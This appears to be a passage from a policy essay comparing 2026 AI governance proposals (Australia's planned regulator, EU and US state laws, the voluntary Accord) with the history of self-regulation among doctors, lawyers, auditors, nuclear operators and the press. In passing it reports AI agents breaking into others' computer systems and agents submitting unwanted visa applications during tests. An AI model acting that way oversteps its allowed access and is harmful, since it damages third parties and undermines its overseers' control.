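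By contrast, another recommendation is that the government explore protection for companies that report incidents and near misses, modelled on Australia's "limited use" rules, which restrict how authorities can use what a company tells them after a cyber attack. The case for this is strong when only the developer knows what happened, as with OpenAI in August. The drawback is that the company's own report may be the best evidence against it. The parliamentary committee proposed barring regulators from using the reported information to impose penalties but letting them investigate independently, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). That would work only if regulators could obtain the evidence themselves.

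The committee's final report, which the firm summarised on 2 December, makes 46 recommendations. They do not change the law, but they are more specific than the government about evaluation. The report proposes embedded evaluators with "employee-like access" to a developer's systems and activities. Developers that train their models abroad, as the leading ones do, could meet the requirement through other countries' AI safety institutes. They would then not have to admit a separate team of inspectors for every country they sell in, but Australia's oversight would depend on institutes such as the American one, whose independence is in doubt.

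The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test the models and investigate incidents. The question is fair, although the society has an interest in the answer as a professional body. The committee also recommended more money for the AI Safety Institute.

### Did the breach cause the proposal?

The Australian government was already planning a law on AI before it knew about the breach. It had set up the AI Safety Institute, which Ayres and Charlton announced in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, before the incidents of 2026. In July 2026 it promised national standards for AI in *AI in Australia's interests*, a ministerial press release by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton. Albanese said that the new Office of AI would draft the standards and that legislation would probably reach Parliament in early 2027,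 according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*.

The July plan, as Information Age reported it, centred on data centres' energy use and payment for Australian artists and writers. By 6 October the government was consulting on mandatory standards that also covered the safety of frontier models, according to International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026). Since July, OpenAI had reported the breach, and PM&C had asked the Rapid Review to help shape the standards. On 12 October the parliamentary committee wrote to the prime minister, and each of the six duties he announced in November reflects a recommendation in its letter.

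The breach therefore seems to have changed the planned law's contents more than its timing, since ministers still expected to introduce it in 2027. This resembles Bundaberg, where work on reform had also begun before the scandal. The government might have added frontier safety rules anyway, since it had also promised in its July release to "keep Australians safe", but it announced the new regulator only after the breach.

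The plan faces no obvious party-political obstacle so far. According to HeadTopics, the opposition welcomed the new safeguards but warned the government not to stifle innovation. That support may weaken once a bill sets out definitions and penalties.

### Binding rules older than the incidents

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test models, restrict a model's availability on the EU market or withdraw it, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

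The Commission's powers began less than three weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, but legislators had set that date two years earlier. They acted in anticipation of what powerful models might do, not in response to a disaster. The Act may also be a poor fit for incidents like those of 2026. Its duties on developers mostly apply to models that a company has put on the EU market, so a break-in by an unreleased model might fall outside them.

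California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, asked a group of experts for advice, and signed the transparency law in September 2025, after they had reported. California thus had a review and a statute without a scandal, much as English solicitors had with Clementi. The law might not have required a report of the Medicare breach, because it counts a developer's loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if the loss causes death or injury.

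Other states have followed. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent compliance audits, starting in 2028. Connecticut's narrower measures cover internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes the state laws as responses to the fear that increasingly autonomous AI could cause catastrophic harm, and notes that the likelihood and timing of the worst risks remain uncertain. In 2026 California also enacted SB 813, on independent verifiers, and AB 1405, on AI auditors, but legislators had introduced both bills in 2025.

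### Washington and London

The US federal government has no equivalent. According to Tam, the Trump administration has largely favoured voluntary, industry-led safeguards, including the Accord and government evaluations of models' cyber capabilities. Members of both parties in Congress have proposed bills that would require independent audits, incident reports, evaluation before release, and ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems. None had become law by late November.

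The bills and the Accord overlap considerably, since both rely on outside auditors. Much of the disagreement is over whether a company may refuse. The incidents have not settled that question, but they seem to have influenced the Accord, which promises that companies will make sure their models "do not hack into systems."

Britain, where scandals did much to change how doctors are regulated, has not proposed a binding regime for frontier developers. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in early December that a recent surge in cyber attacks showed the need for action, and that humans must "remain in control". The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported on 4 December that his government wanted to use its G20 presidency to form a "coalition of the willing" on AI regulation. He planned to outline his ideas at a G20 meeting in Florida later that month.

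That day King Charles launched the Dumfries House Principles for AI at Buckingham Palace, with executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia present. The principles say that companies that develop and deploy AI should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The companies helped to write the principles, which were not designed to shape regulation and create no new way to enforce that responsibility.

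### The stage each jurisdiction has reached

The table marks each measure as proposed, enacted (passed but not yet in effect), in force or voluntary, and shows whether the incidents led to it.

| Jurisdiction | Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Link to the 2026 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Mandatory duties and a new regulator | Proposed; legislation due in 2027 | Strong, though the government had already planned a law on AI |
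| European Union | AI Act duties on general-purpose models | In force; enforcement powers since August 2026 | None; adopted in 2024 |
| California | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | In force since January 2026 | None; signed in 2025 |
| New York | RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027 | None; signed in 2025 |
| Illinois | SB 315, with annual audits | Enacted; audits begin in 2028 | No clear link; Tam groups it with the other state laws |
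| United States (federal) | Bills on audits, reporting and shutdown | Proposed | Some of the same concerns, but no statute |
| United States (federal) | The Accord | Voluntary | Probable, since it mentions hacking |
| United Kingdom | G20 coalition on AI regulation | At the stage of ideas | Burnham cited recent cyber attacks in general |

Only Australia has clearly moved from scandal to inquiry to a proposal for imposed oversight. It did so in about two months but has not yet imposed anything. The US federal government is at the inquiry stage, with the FTC and Senator Hawley investigating while the White House relies on voluntary promises. Britain has held no comparable inquiry into the incidents. The EU and California already impose oversight, and New York and Illinois have enacted laws to do so, but none of these laws resulted from a scandal. The EU, California and New York laws predate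 the break-ins, so they are not evidence that scandal leads to regulation.

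## Does the pattern predict how AI self-governance will end?

The break-ins of 2026 put AI developers somewhere near the start of the sequence that cost British doctors control of the GMC. Anyone who expects the developers to end up in the same place is relying on an argument with five premises:

1. A body with an interest in leniency towards the people it regulates enforces its rules weakly.
2. Some of the resulting failures become public.
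3. Inquiries into those failures blame the structure of regulation as well as the individuals.
4. Governments then pass laws that impose oversight.
5. AI developers' voluntary regimes share the features that drove this sequence.

These five premises lead to the conclusion that governments will impose oversight on AI developers too. Even if each premise is likely, all five together may be unlikely. To use an invented figure, if each had a four-in-five chance of holding once the earlier ones held, all five would hold only about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The one-in-three figure is not the probability of regulation, because governments sometimes legislate without a scandal, as they did for English solicitors.

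### Leniency

Webb, a law professor, sat on the council of his local law society in New Zealand and helped to sift complaints for the national one. In *Are Lawyers Regulatable?*, he explains leniency by arguing that lawyers learn to bend rules in their clients' favour and read the rules on their own conduct the same way. A rule against "disgraceful" conduct covers whatever other lawyers find disgraceful. Discipline therefore tends to fall on behaviour that harms the profession's standing and on lawyers at its margins. AI developers have more room than lawyers to read rules in their own favour, because each developer also writes its own rules.

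American auditors had mutual checks that were stricter on paper than anything AI developers have agreed to. Firms that audited public companies reviewed one another every three years, and a private Public Oversight Board oversaw the reviews. Around the start of 2002, weeks after Enron went bankrupt, Deloitte gave a clean report to Arthur Andersen, which had approved Enron's accounts. Reviewers looked at a firm's procedures and a sample of its audits, so Deloitte was not endorsing the Enron audit. Still, a firm has little reason to be harsh on a rival when it may be reviewed next.

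One bad review cannot show whether a voluntary scheme generally changes behaviour. Andrew King and Michael Lenox tried to measure this for the American chemical industry in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's trade association later required its members to adopt Responsible Care, a safety and environmental code with no outside inspections and no real penalties. King and Lenox compared toxic emissions from members' and non-members' plants between 1987 and 1996, allowing for each plant's size and line of business.

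They found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members, and some evidence that they improved more slowly. More polluting companies were also more likely to belong. The comparison could miss some benefits, since non-members may have copied the members' practices. But in 2013 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, who allowed for the fact that companies choose whether to join, estimated that membership raised a plant's air pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16%.

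Nuclear power is the best counterexample. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its inspectors visit each plant about every two years and rate it, and the heads of the other utilities learn the ratings. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania, because operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute had criticised the plant for years. It then pressed the owner's board to change the company's senior management, and the chairman and president left in 1988.

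The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), attributes the institute's strength to the operators' belief that another bad accident at any plant could ruin them all. AI developers have reason to think the same way, since one company's disaster could bring strict rules for everyone. But most American utilities were local monopolies, so they could share their mistakes without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and have more to hide from each other. The utilities also knew that the NRC could shut a plant that ignored the institute, but SAFA, the AI companies' planned standards body, has no such agency behind it.

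Webb doubts that replacing self-regulation would cure the problem, because clients would still be unable to judge legal work and much of it would still happen in private. State regulators do miss serious failures. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid, damage that neither the NRC nor the institute had caught. This is a good reason not to expect too much from a state regulator, but it weakens the prediction much less, because governments can take over from a lenient self-regulator and then do no better.

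### Whether failures come out

A failure can cause a scandal only if somebody outside the organisation learns of it. King and Lenox could do their study because Congress had responded to Bhopal with a 1986 law that made plants report their toxic releases publicly. Without that law, nobody could have tested the chemical companies' claims about their code. The nuclear institute keeps its ratings confidential, which helps operators to be frank with it but prevents the public from checking the ratings.

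When AI agents break into someone else's computers, the victim may notice. The breaches of 2026 became public within months, far sooner than the deaths at Bristol. In another case, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website during tests between May and August, according to New York Times reporting cited in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The incident was public by mid-October.

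Outsiders have no record, however, when a developer skips a safety test or reinterprets its threshold after a bad result. Employees might speak out, as Stephen Bolsin did at Bristol, but his figures took years to have any effect. Scandals over break-ins are therefore much more likely than scandals over weak testing, even if weak testing is the greater danger.

### Whom inquiries blame

The inquiries into Bristol and Shipman criticised institutions as well as people, and so did Lord Justice Leveson's inquiry into the British press. The News of the World, a Sunday newspaper, had hacked into people's voicemail, including that of the murdered schoolgirl Milly Dowler. The Press Complaints Commission, which the newspapers funded, reported in 2009 that it had found no evidence the practice was widespread. It withdrew that conclusion in 2011. In November 2012 Leveson concluded that the Commission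 was not really a regulator.

An inquiry can blame the structure of oversight and still recommend more self-regulation. President Carter's commission on Three Mile Island, led by John Kemeny, called for fundamental changes at the NRC, the federal agency that already regulated the nuclear industry, and also urged the industry to set and police its own standards.

Some of the American inquiries into AI may never reach the question of structure, because they treat the problem mainly as misconduct under current law. The FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive practices by particular companies. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned that companies could use safety fears to lobby for rules that keep out competitors, according to a law firm's summary, Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force led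 by Jay Clayton, is to consider how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. Australia's Rapid Review of the Medicare breach came closer to the question by recommending that the government consider making AI companies report incidents.

### Whether governments legislate

History seems to support the prediction. *Of course the government should regulate AI*, an L.A. Times opinion column, argues that regulation of a technology almost always comes well after its harms have become obvious. Congress created the SEC, the federal securities regulator, in 1934, five years after the stock market crash. Doctors identified black lung, a disease of coal miners, in the mid-19th century, but the federal government did not begin regulating coal dust until 1969. In *New rules?*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Davies and Smakman (2024) found that Britain's rules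 on medicines, finance and carbon emissions similarly grew as harm accumulated.

The US Congress passed an auditing law only after a second scandal followed Enron's collapse. By June 2002 the House of Representatives had passed a mild bill, but the Senate had not yet voted on a stronger one. On 25 June WorldCom, a telephone company, admitted that it had hidden billions of dollars in expenses, and within three weeks the Senate passed its bill by 97 votes to none. The resulting Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, whose members the SEC appoints, to inspect the auditors of public companies. Its inspections replaced the reviews in which audit firms had judged each other.

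The British press kept control of its own regulation after a scandal just as notorious. Leveson recommended that newspapers set up a new regulator and that a statute provide for an official body to check and recognise it. The prime minister, David Cameron, objected to the statute on the day the report came out. In 2013 the main parties settled on a royal charter instead, a document the Crown issues without an Act of Parliament. Most large newspapers refused to seek recognition under the charter and launched their own regulator, the Independent Press Standards Organisation, in September 2014. Parliament had also passed a rule that could make publishers outside the recognised system pay their opponents' legal costs even in cases the publishers won. No government brought the rule into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2024.

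Newspapers had a principled argument against state control and could make it to millions of readers. AI developers have a weaker argument but an ally in the White House. The Democrats, however, won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a 56–44 Senate majority (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Voters seem to want action on AI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote.

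But President Trump can veto a bill, which Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects to favour light rules. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Some Republicans do support limits on AI, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports no clear consensus on which ideas could reach a final bill. A law that the president opposes is therefore unlikely before 2029 unless many Republicans change their minds.

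### The schemes that survived

The examples of regulation after a crash or a disease, like most histories of professional reform, suffer from selection bias because they were chosen from cases that ended in a new law. Historians can show that most reforms followed a scandal, but the prediction depends on the share of scandals that lead to reform, which may be much smaller.

Most of the self-regulating bodies that governments replace may have had a scandal, even if most scandals don't lead to replacement. Suppose there are 100 such bodies, and 40 of them have a scandal in a given decade. Governments replace ten of the 100, including eight that had a scandal. A study of only the replaced bodies would find a scandal in 80% of cases, but governments replaced only 20% of the bodies that had one.

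Some self-regulators have survived. The Advertising Standards Authority, which the industry set up and pays for, has judged complaints about British advertisements since 1962, and official enforcers can act against advertisers who defy it. British engineers also kept their voluntary scheme. Among the better-known failures, Bristol, Shipman, Bundaberg and Enron led to oversight being imposed, while the cases of Paterson, Duntsch, Wirick and the News of the World did not. These eight cases can't be used to estimate the true rate, since all of them became famous. A proper estimate would need a list of self-regulators chosen without regard to their fate and followed for decades, and nobody seems to have compiled one.

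### Whether AI resembles the cases

Like the self-regulating professions, AI developers write, interpret and apply their own rules, which is the feature that best explains leniency. They also share the professions' secrecy, because outsiders see little of what happens before a model's release. But AI's voluntary regimes have no statutory body that governments could reform, as Parliament reformed the GMC. Responsible Care and the press regulators resemble the AI schemes more than the GMC does, because companies created them by agreement. Schemes of that kind have ended in more varied ways than medical self-regulation, so counting only doctors and lawyers makes imposed oversight look more certain than it is.

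The lack of an existing body to take over does not rule out a similar end for AI self-governance, since Congress built the auditors' board from nothing in 2002. The US government can also act against a developer without a new regulator. About a month before Demis Hassabis proposed his standards body in July 2026, Washington had shown that it could switch off the most powerful AI models overnight, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. The model affected was Anthropic's Fable 5, and the Cato Institute says the government used export controls. No medical regulator could have closed a whole hospital group so abruptly. But Cato complains that nobody has defined when the government may use this power, and an improvised ban is a poor substitute for regular inspection.

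### Five endings

The end of AI self-governance could take at least five forms, which may differ between countries or follow one another in the same one.

A government could create a new regulator. Australia has gone furthest, and Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the Australian government accepted all 18 of the Rapid Review's recommendations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June for a US agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with legal power to block unsafe models. In Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. The more modest FRONTIER Act would instead empower an existing official, the commerce secretary, to suspend work on a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring.

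A state could instead recognise an industry body and supervise it. Congress did this for brokers in 1938, when it let their association, now succeeded by FINRA, regulate them under the SEC. Hassabis wanted his AI body to follow a similar path. Developers would first submit models voluntarily, and once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the US market. The board would have an independent majority, according to TechCentral, which reports that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan. SAFA has no supervisor so far, but the White House asked the companies only to agree on standards first, so recognition could come later. As the press shows, however, recognition attracts few of the companies that matter if they can refuse it without penalty.

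Self-governance could also survive because the companies fear something worse. The nuclear institute has lasted beside the NRC for more than 40 years for that reason. The Accord fits this outcome best, because its signatories accepted that it might become law. The task force must send its recommendations to the president in February 2027, and Clayton has said it is considering mandatory incident reports. MeriTalk reports that he said of AI that hacks websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." The FTC's investigation adds pressure.

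The threat of regulation works only while companies believe it. In 1989 a British minister told newspapers that they were in the "last chance saloon", and in 1993 an official review called for a statutory tribunal. Ministers did not create one, and the Press Complaints Commission lasted another two decades, through the phone-hacking years. American signals on AI have also been mixed. In June Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine models before release, but by late September he was praising corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

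A voluntary scheme may instead help block a stronger law. Companies can point to it as proof that no law is needed, or ask for a weak national law that overrides stricter local ones. The L.A. Times columnist suspects the AI industry of wanting regulation only on its own terms, and Baker Botts reports that the administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation in favour of self-policing. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

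But the companies have lost several of these fights. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year halt to state AI laws. Connecticut's governor signed an AI law in 2026 over the objections of CCIA, a technology trade group. The original version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for audits and incident reports. In November Lori Trahan, a Democrat who wrote the bill with a Republican colleague, released a summary of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand.

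The argument for one national law is partly self-serving, but it also concerns small businesses. Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, says that conflicting state rules would cost them most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, fears even a three-year ban on state rules would be too long because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His worry is reasonable, given how long reforms of the professions took.

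The remaining possibility is that self-governance decays and nothing replaces it. Developers would keep publishing policies while quietly weakening them, and no government would step in. There is already evidence of this. Anthropic has dropped its pledge to pause, OpenAI's framework lets it relax its requirements if a rival does, and companies can choose which pledges to sign. The Accord's deadlines on 31 December will be an early test, because missing them would carry no set penalty. Complete decay is unlikely in the United States as long as California's law remains in force, because it requires large developers to publish a framework, although that framework can be weak.

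Australia is heading for a new regulator, and the EU already imposes oversight without having waited for a scandal. In the United States, the evidence from 2026 mostly suggests that self-governance will survive at the federal level under a threat of legislation that companies may not fully believe, while the attempt to override the states continues. Government recognition of self-governance would require the White House to revive a plan it has let stall.

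### The delays applied to 2026

If the July attack on Hugging Face and the September news of the Medicare breach count as the scandal, one can add the delays from the earlier cases to 2026.

| Interval | Earlier cases | Counted from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public scandal to statute (Merrison, Bristol, Shipman, Bundaberg) | 4 to 8 years | 2030 to 2034 |
| Public scandal to new body at work (the same four) | 5 to 9 years | 2031 to 2035 |
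| First warning to new body at work (the same four) | 7 to 17 years | 2033 to 2043 |
| Bankruptcy to statute (Enron) | 8 months | March 2027, counting from July 2026 |

The forecasts in the last two rows differ widely because they use different precedents. If the break-ins were the first warning and the real scandal is still to come, a new body might not start work until the 2040s. If they resemble Enron, the pattern suggests Congress will act by next spring, which hardly anyone in Washington expects.

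The dates of the professional cases cannot be used to forecast when AI self-governance will end. Four cases are too few, and all four were included because they ended in a new body. Cases that produced no new body, such as Paterson's, would have no end date. The medical reforms also needed long reviews to decide what to do, whereas Congress already has bills on audits, incident reports and emergency shutdowns. Australia expects to introduce its legislation in 2027. If Parliament passes it that year, the statute will have come one year after the scandal, compared with four years in the fastest professional case.

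### How strong the prediction is

The evidence is strongest for the claim that a voluntary scheme without outside penalties will be lenient with its members. Responsible Care provides quantitative evidence for this, and the auditors' reviews and medical discipline point the same way. This deserves a lot of weight in deciding how much to trust the Accord. The nuclear institute shows that a scheme can do better, but it worked alongside a state regulator and its members mostly did not compete with each other.

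More AI failures will almost certainly become public, at least when they involve break-ins. The historical record is much less useful for predicting what governments will do next. Oversight followed some scandals and not others, and nobody knows how often it does. In Britain it came when ministers wanted it and had the votes, but in the United States in 2026 the president and the incoming majority in Congress disagree about it.

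The history of the professions suggests that governments that already want to oversee AI developers are quite likely to impose oversight, and some have acted. It gives no good reason to expect a federal regulator in the United States by any particular date. A second serious incident could change that quickly, as the WorldCom scandal did for auditing in 2002, because the bills are already written.

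## Separating judgement from advocacy

Anyone who sets up a body to oversee AI developers has to decide which jobs it may combine. British reformers of the professions made two separations that people often confuse. They separated regulation from advocacy, so that the body enforcing the rules no longer lobbies for the people who must follow them. They also separated investigation from adjudication, so that whoever brings a case against a practitioner does not also decide it.

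A regulator that lobbies for its members has a reason to treat them leniently, which mostly harms the public. An investigator who also acts as judge has already concluded that there is a case to answer, which mainly puts the accused at risk. A body can have either fault without the other. The old GMC left lobbying to the doctors' union, the BMA, but judged the cases it investigated, while the Law Society lobbied but left serious cases to a separate tribunal.

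### The Solicitors Regulation Authority

The Law Society began to separate regulating solicitors from representing them before Parliament required it. After Clementi's report, it moved its regulatory work to a new board in January 2006, which became the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) a year later. The Legal Services Act 2007 made the split compulsory for every legal profession. It required the Legal Services Board, which supervises the legal regulators, to write rules to stop a professional body's lobbying from interfering with its regulation and, as far as practicable, to keep decisions about the two separate.

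The Act did not fully separate the SRA from the Law Society. Parliament still formally recognised the Law Society as the regulator but required it to delegate the work to the SRA. The SRA was not a separate legal entity until 2021, when it became a company with the Law Society as its only member. The Act also gave all the legal regulators the objective of encouraging an "independent, strong, diverse and effective legal profession", which Boon lists beside protecting consumers and promoting competition. The SRA could therefore find some support in the statute for being lenient.

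People still disagree about how independent the legal regulators are, partly because they mean different things by "independent". Lawyers traditionally meant that the profession was independent of the state. Boon (2017), in *Innovation and Change in the Regulation of Legal Services*, writes that government agencies in England and Wales reversed this argument and now use "independent regulation" to mean regulation independent of lawyers. The SRA is much closer to the agencies' meaning than the old Law Society was, but it doesn't fully meet either definition.

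The barristers' case shows that a professional body can still influence a regulator it has set up. In 2013 the Legal Services Board found that the Bar Council, which represents barristers, had improperly influenced its regulatory arm over the rule on which clients barristers must accept. In 2016 the Competition and Markets Authority recommended a review of whether the legal regulators were independent enough, but ministers postponed it.

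As the SRA moved away from advocacy, it took on more adjudication. In 2022 the government raised the largest fine the SRA could impose on a solicitor or traditional law firm from £2,000 to £25,000. The Law Society objected that the SRA would be investigator, prosecutor and judge in many more cases. A solicitor can appeal against such a fine to the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal. The tribunal also hears the most serious cases from the start, and only it can strike a solicitor off.

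### The adjudicator that never opened

Dame Janet Smith wanted a complete separation of investigation from adjudication for doctors. McDonald (2011) calls an independent tribunal one of the "central planks" of her fifth report. The Health and Social Care Act 2008 created one, the Office of the Health Professions Adjudicator (OHPA). The GMC would keep investigating and prosecuting doctors, and OHPA's tribunals would hear the cases. According to an official note, *Office of the Health Professions Adjudicator*, OHPA was due to take over the GMC's hearings on 1 April 2011 and those of the opticians' regulator later.

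The government changed in May 2010, and the new ministers scrapped OHPA before it had heard a case. Iacobucci's *GPs retain right to self-regulation after Government scraps new fitness-to-practise adjudicator* reported that they told the GMC to set up an independent tribunal itself. The GMC planned to consult on faster, cheaper procedures. The headline was misleading, because half of the GMC's council were already lay members and doctors elected none of them. But the GMC kept control of a function that Parliament had voted to take away. Section 231 of the *Health and Social Care Act 2012* abolished OHPA, and McDonald remarked that hardly anyone noticed, because the same bill contained a bitterly disputed reorganisation of the National Health Service.

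The GMC's substitute, the Medical Practitioners Tribunal Service (MPTS), opened in June 2012. Its first chair, the judge David Pearl, had led the tribunal that heard appeals about care standards. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2012) noted that the service would answer directly to Parliament but the GMC would still pay for it. Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, described it as part of the GMC but "operationally separate" from the staff who handle complaints, investigate and present cases.

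GMC staff still decide which cases reach the tribunal. According to Mondaq's *An Overview Of The GMC Fitness To Practise Process For Doctors*, members of the public made 10,717 complaints in 2025 and doctors' employers made only 190. The GMC closes many complaints at the first reading or passes them to the employer, and it investigates the serious ones. Two senior staff, one medically qualified and one not, then consider whether there is a realistic prospect of proving the allegations and showing that the doctor is unfit to practise. If so, the case can go to a tribunal. In 1990 a single member of the Council could close a case after reading the papers.

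| | Solicitors in England and Wales | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | The SRA | The GMC |
| Who decides the most serious cases | The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal, whose members a senior judge appoints | An MPTS tribunal, inside the GMC |
| Who can appeal against a lenient decision | The SRA | The GMC, or the Professional Standards Authority (PSA), which oversees it |
| Who speaks for the profession | The Law Society, the SRA's only member | The BMA |

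### The Bawa-Garba case

*Changing how the GMC decides on doctors' fitness to practise*, a later government consultation, proposed making the MPTS a statutory committee of the GMC and giving the GMC a new right to appeal against the tribunal's decisions. Both changes took effect at the end of 2015 and followed from the separation. Once the tribunal decided cases independently, the GMC could lose one, and it needed a way to challenge decisions it thought left patients at risk.

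In February 2011 a six-year-old boy, Jack Adcock, died of sepsis at Leicester Royal Infirmary. Hadiza Bawa-Garba, the trainee doctor treating him, had made serious mistakes while covering for absent colleagues on a day when the hospital's computer system failed. A jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter in 2015. In June 2017 an MPTS tribunal suspended her for a year rather than striking her off, partly because of the hospital's failings. The GMC appealed, and in January 2018 the High Court struck her off. That August the Court of Appeal restored the suspension, ruling that the tribunal had been entitled to consider the circumstances.

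The case is reasonable evidence that the tribunal was independent. The GMC paid for the service its members sat in, but they refused the GMC the outcome it wanted in a notorious case. The GMC then used its right of appeal to try to overturn their decision. Many doctors concluded that any of them might lose their career for errors made on an understaffed ward, and the BMA's annual meeting passed a vote of no confidence in the GMC.

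Ministers asked Sir Norman Williams, a surgeon, to review how the law treated such deaths. His panel recommended in 2018 that the GMC lose its right of appeal. The law firm Carson McDowell (2026) summarises the panel's reasons. The right had made doctors distrustful of the GMC and reluctant to engage with it, so they reflected less openly on their errors, which was bad for patients. The GMC was also the only health regulator in Britain with such a right, and people thought it was "in effect appealing against itself". A second review, led by the heart surgeon Leslie Hamilton in 2019, reached the same conclusion.

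In November 2018 the SRA persuaded the High Court to strike off three junior solicitors who had been dishonest at work. The tribunal had only suspended them, because it accepted that pressure at work and poor mental health were exceptional circumstances. Lawyers criticised the outcome as harsh, but they could hardly claim that the SRA was appealing against itself, because the tribunal is separate. The GMC's appeals, by contrast, seem strange largely because ministers left its tribunal inside the GMC when they scrapped OHPA.

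Successive governments accepted the Williams recommendation but did not carry it out. In March 2026 the government instead proposed to keep the right and extend it to interim decisions, which restrict a doctor's practice while an investigation continues. The GMC (2026) pointed out in its response that both proposals came from ministers, following Lord Mann's review of antisemitism and racism in the health service. The same draft law would rename the tribunal service but keep it as a GMC committee, and its panels would still decide cases on the GMC's behalf (Odysseos, 2026, *Consultation On The General Medical Council Legislative Framework Reform*).

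Thirteen medical organisations joined a campaign against the GMC keeping its right of appeal. Clinical Services Journal's *Coalition formed to oppose GMC's right of appeal* reports that they pointed to the two reviews, which recommended leaving such appeals to the PSA alone. The dispute is therefore only about which body should bring them. Doctors can appeal against decisions that are too harsh, but patients cannot appeal against ones that are too lenient, so someone must be able to appeal for them. The PSA already can, and it did not bring the original case.

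The BMA began legal action in June. In July, by the BMA's own account (2026), ministers changed their approach to the consultation because they had misdescribed what Lord Mann recommended. On 3 December the government opened a second consultation on a revised draft (Department of Health and Social Care, *Reconsultation on reforming the General Medical Council's legislative framework*, 2026). The law has not changed, so more than eight years after the Williams review, the GMC can still appeal.

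### Independence and trust

Doctors now trust the GMC less than its reformers might have hoped. At the BMA's annual meeting in June 2025, its council chair, Philip Banfield, called for a new regulator for doctors only (BMA, 2025). He cited a survey of doctors in which 82% supported the idea and 6% opposed it. In the same survey, 16% were confident the GMC could protect the public and 61% were not. The BMA is a trade union in a dispute with the GMC and ran the survey itself, so the figures may overstate the discontent, but the gap is very wide.

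Banfield's main complaint was about physician associates, not the separated tribunal. He said the GMC had blurred the line between them and doctors. Physician associates have shorter training, and the GMC has also regulated them since December 2024. He reminded his audience that the BMA's founder had campaigned for a medical regulator.

The survey is weak evidence that the reforms failed, because a regulator that disciplines people should expect some hostility from them. But trust matters in practice. The Williams panel worried that frightened doctors would stop being frank about their mistakes, and a regulator that depends on what practitioners tell it would then learn less. An overseer of AI developers would depend even more on what the companies disclose. Independence is worth having because it improves decisions, but reformers should not expect it to win over the people being regulated.

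### A disputed release decision today

An AI developer can both create a model and be its main assessor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and its senior executives may also lobby on the rules. Greg Brockman, who signed the Accord for OpenAI, has helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns for one national AI rulebook instead of separate state laws.

A hypothetical developer's safety framework requires two months of extra safeguards if a model gives a beginner significant help in making a biological weapon. The company gives 20 volunteers the model and 20 others only a search engine, and asks both groups to plan a difficult laboratory procedure. The group with the model scores 30% higher on average, but scores vary so much that the difference could be chance. The head of safety thinks the model has crossed the threshold, but the head of product disagrees.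 A rival will release its own model in two weeks.

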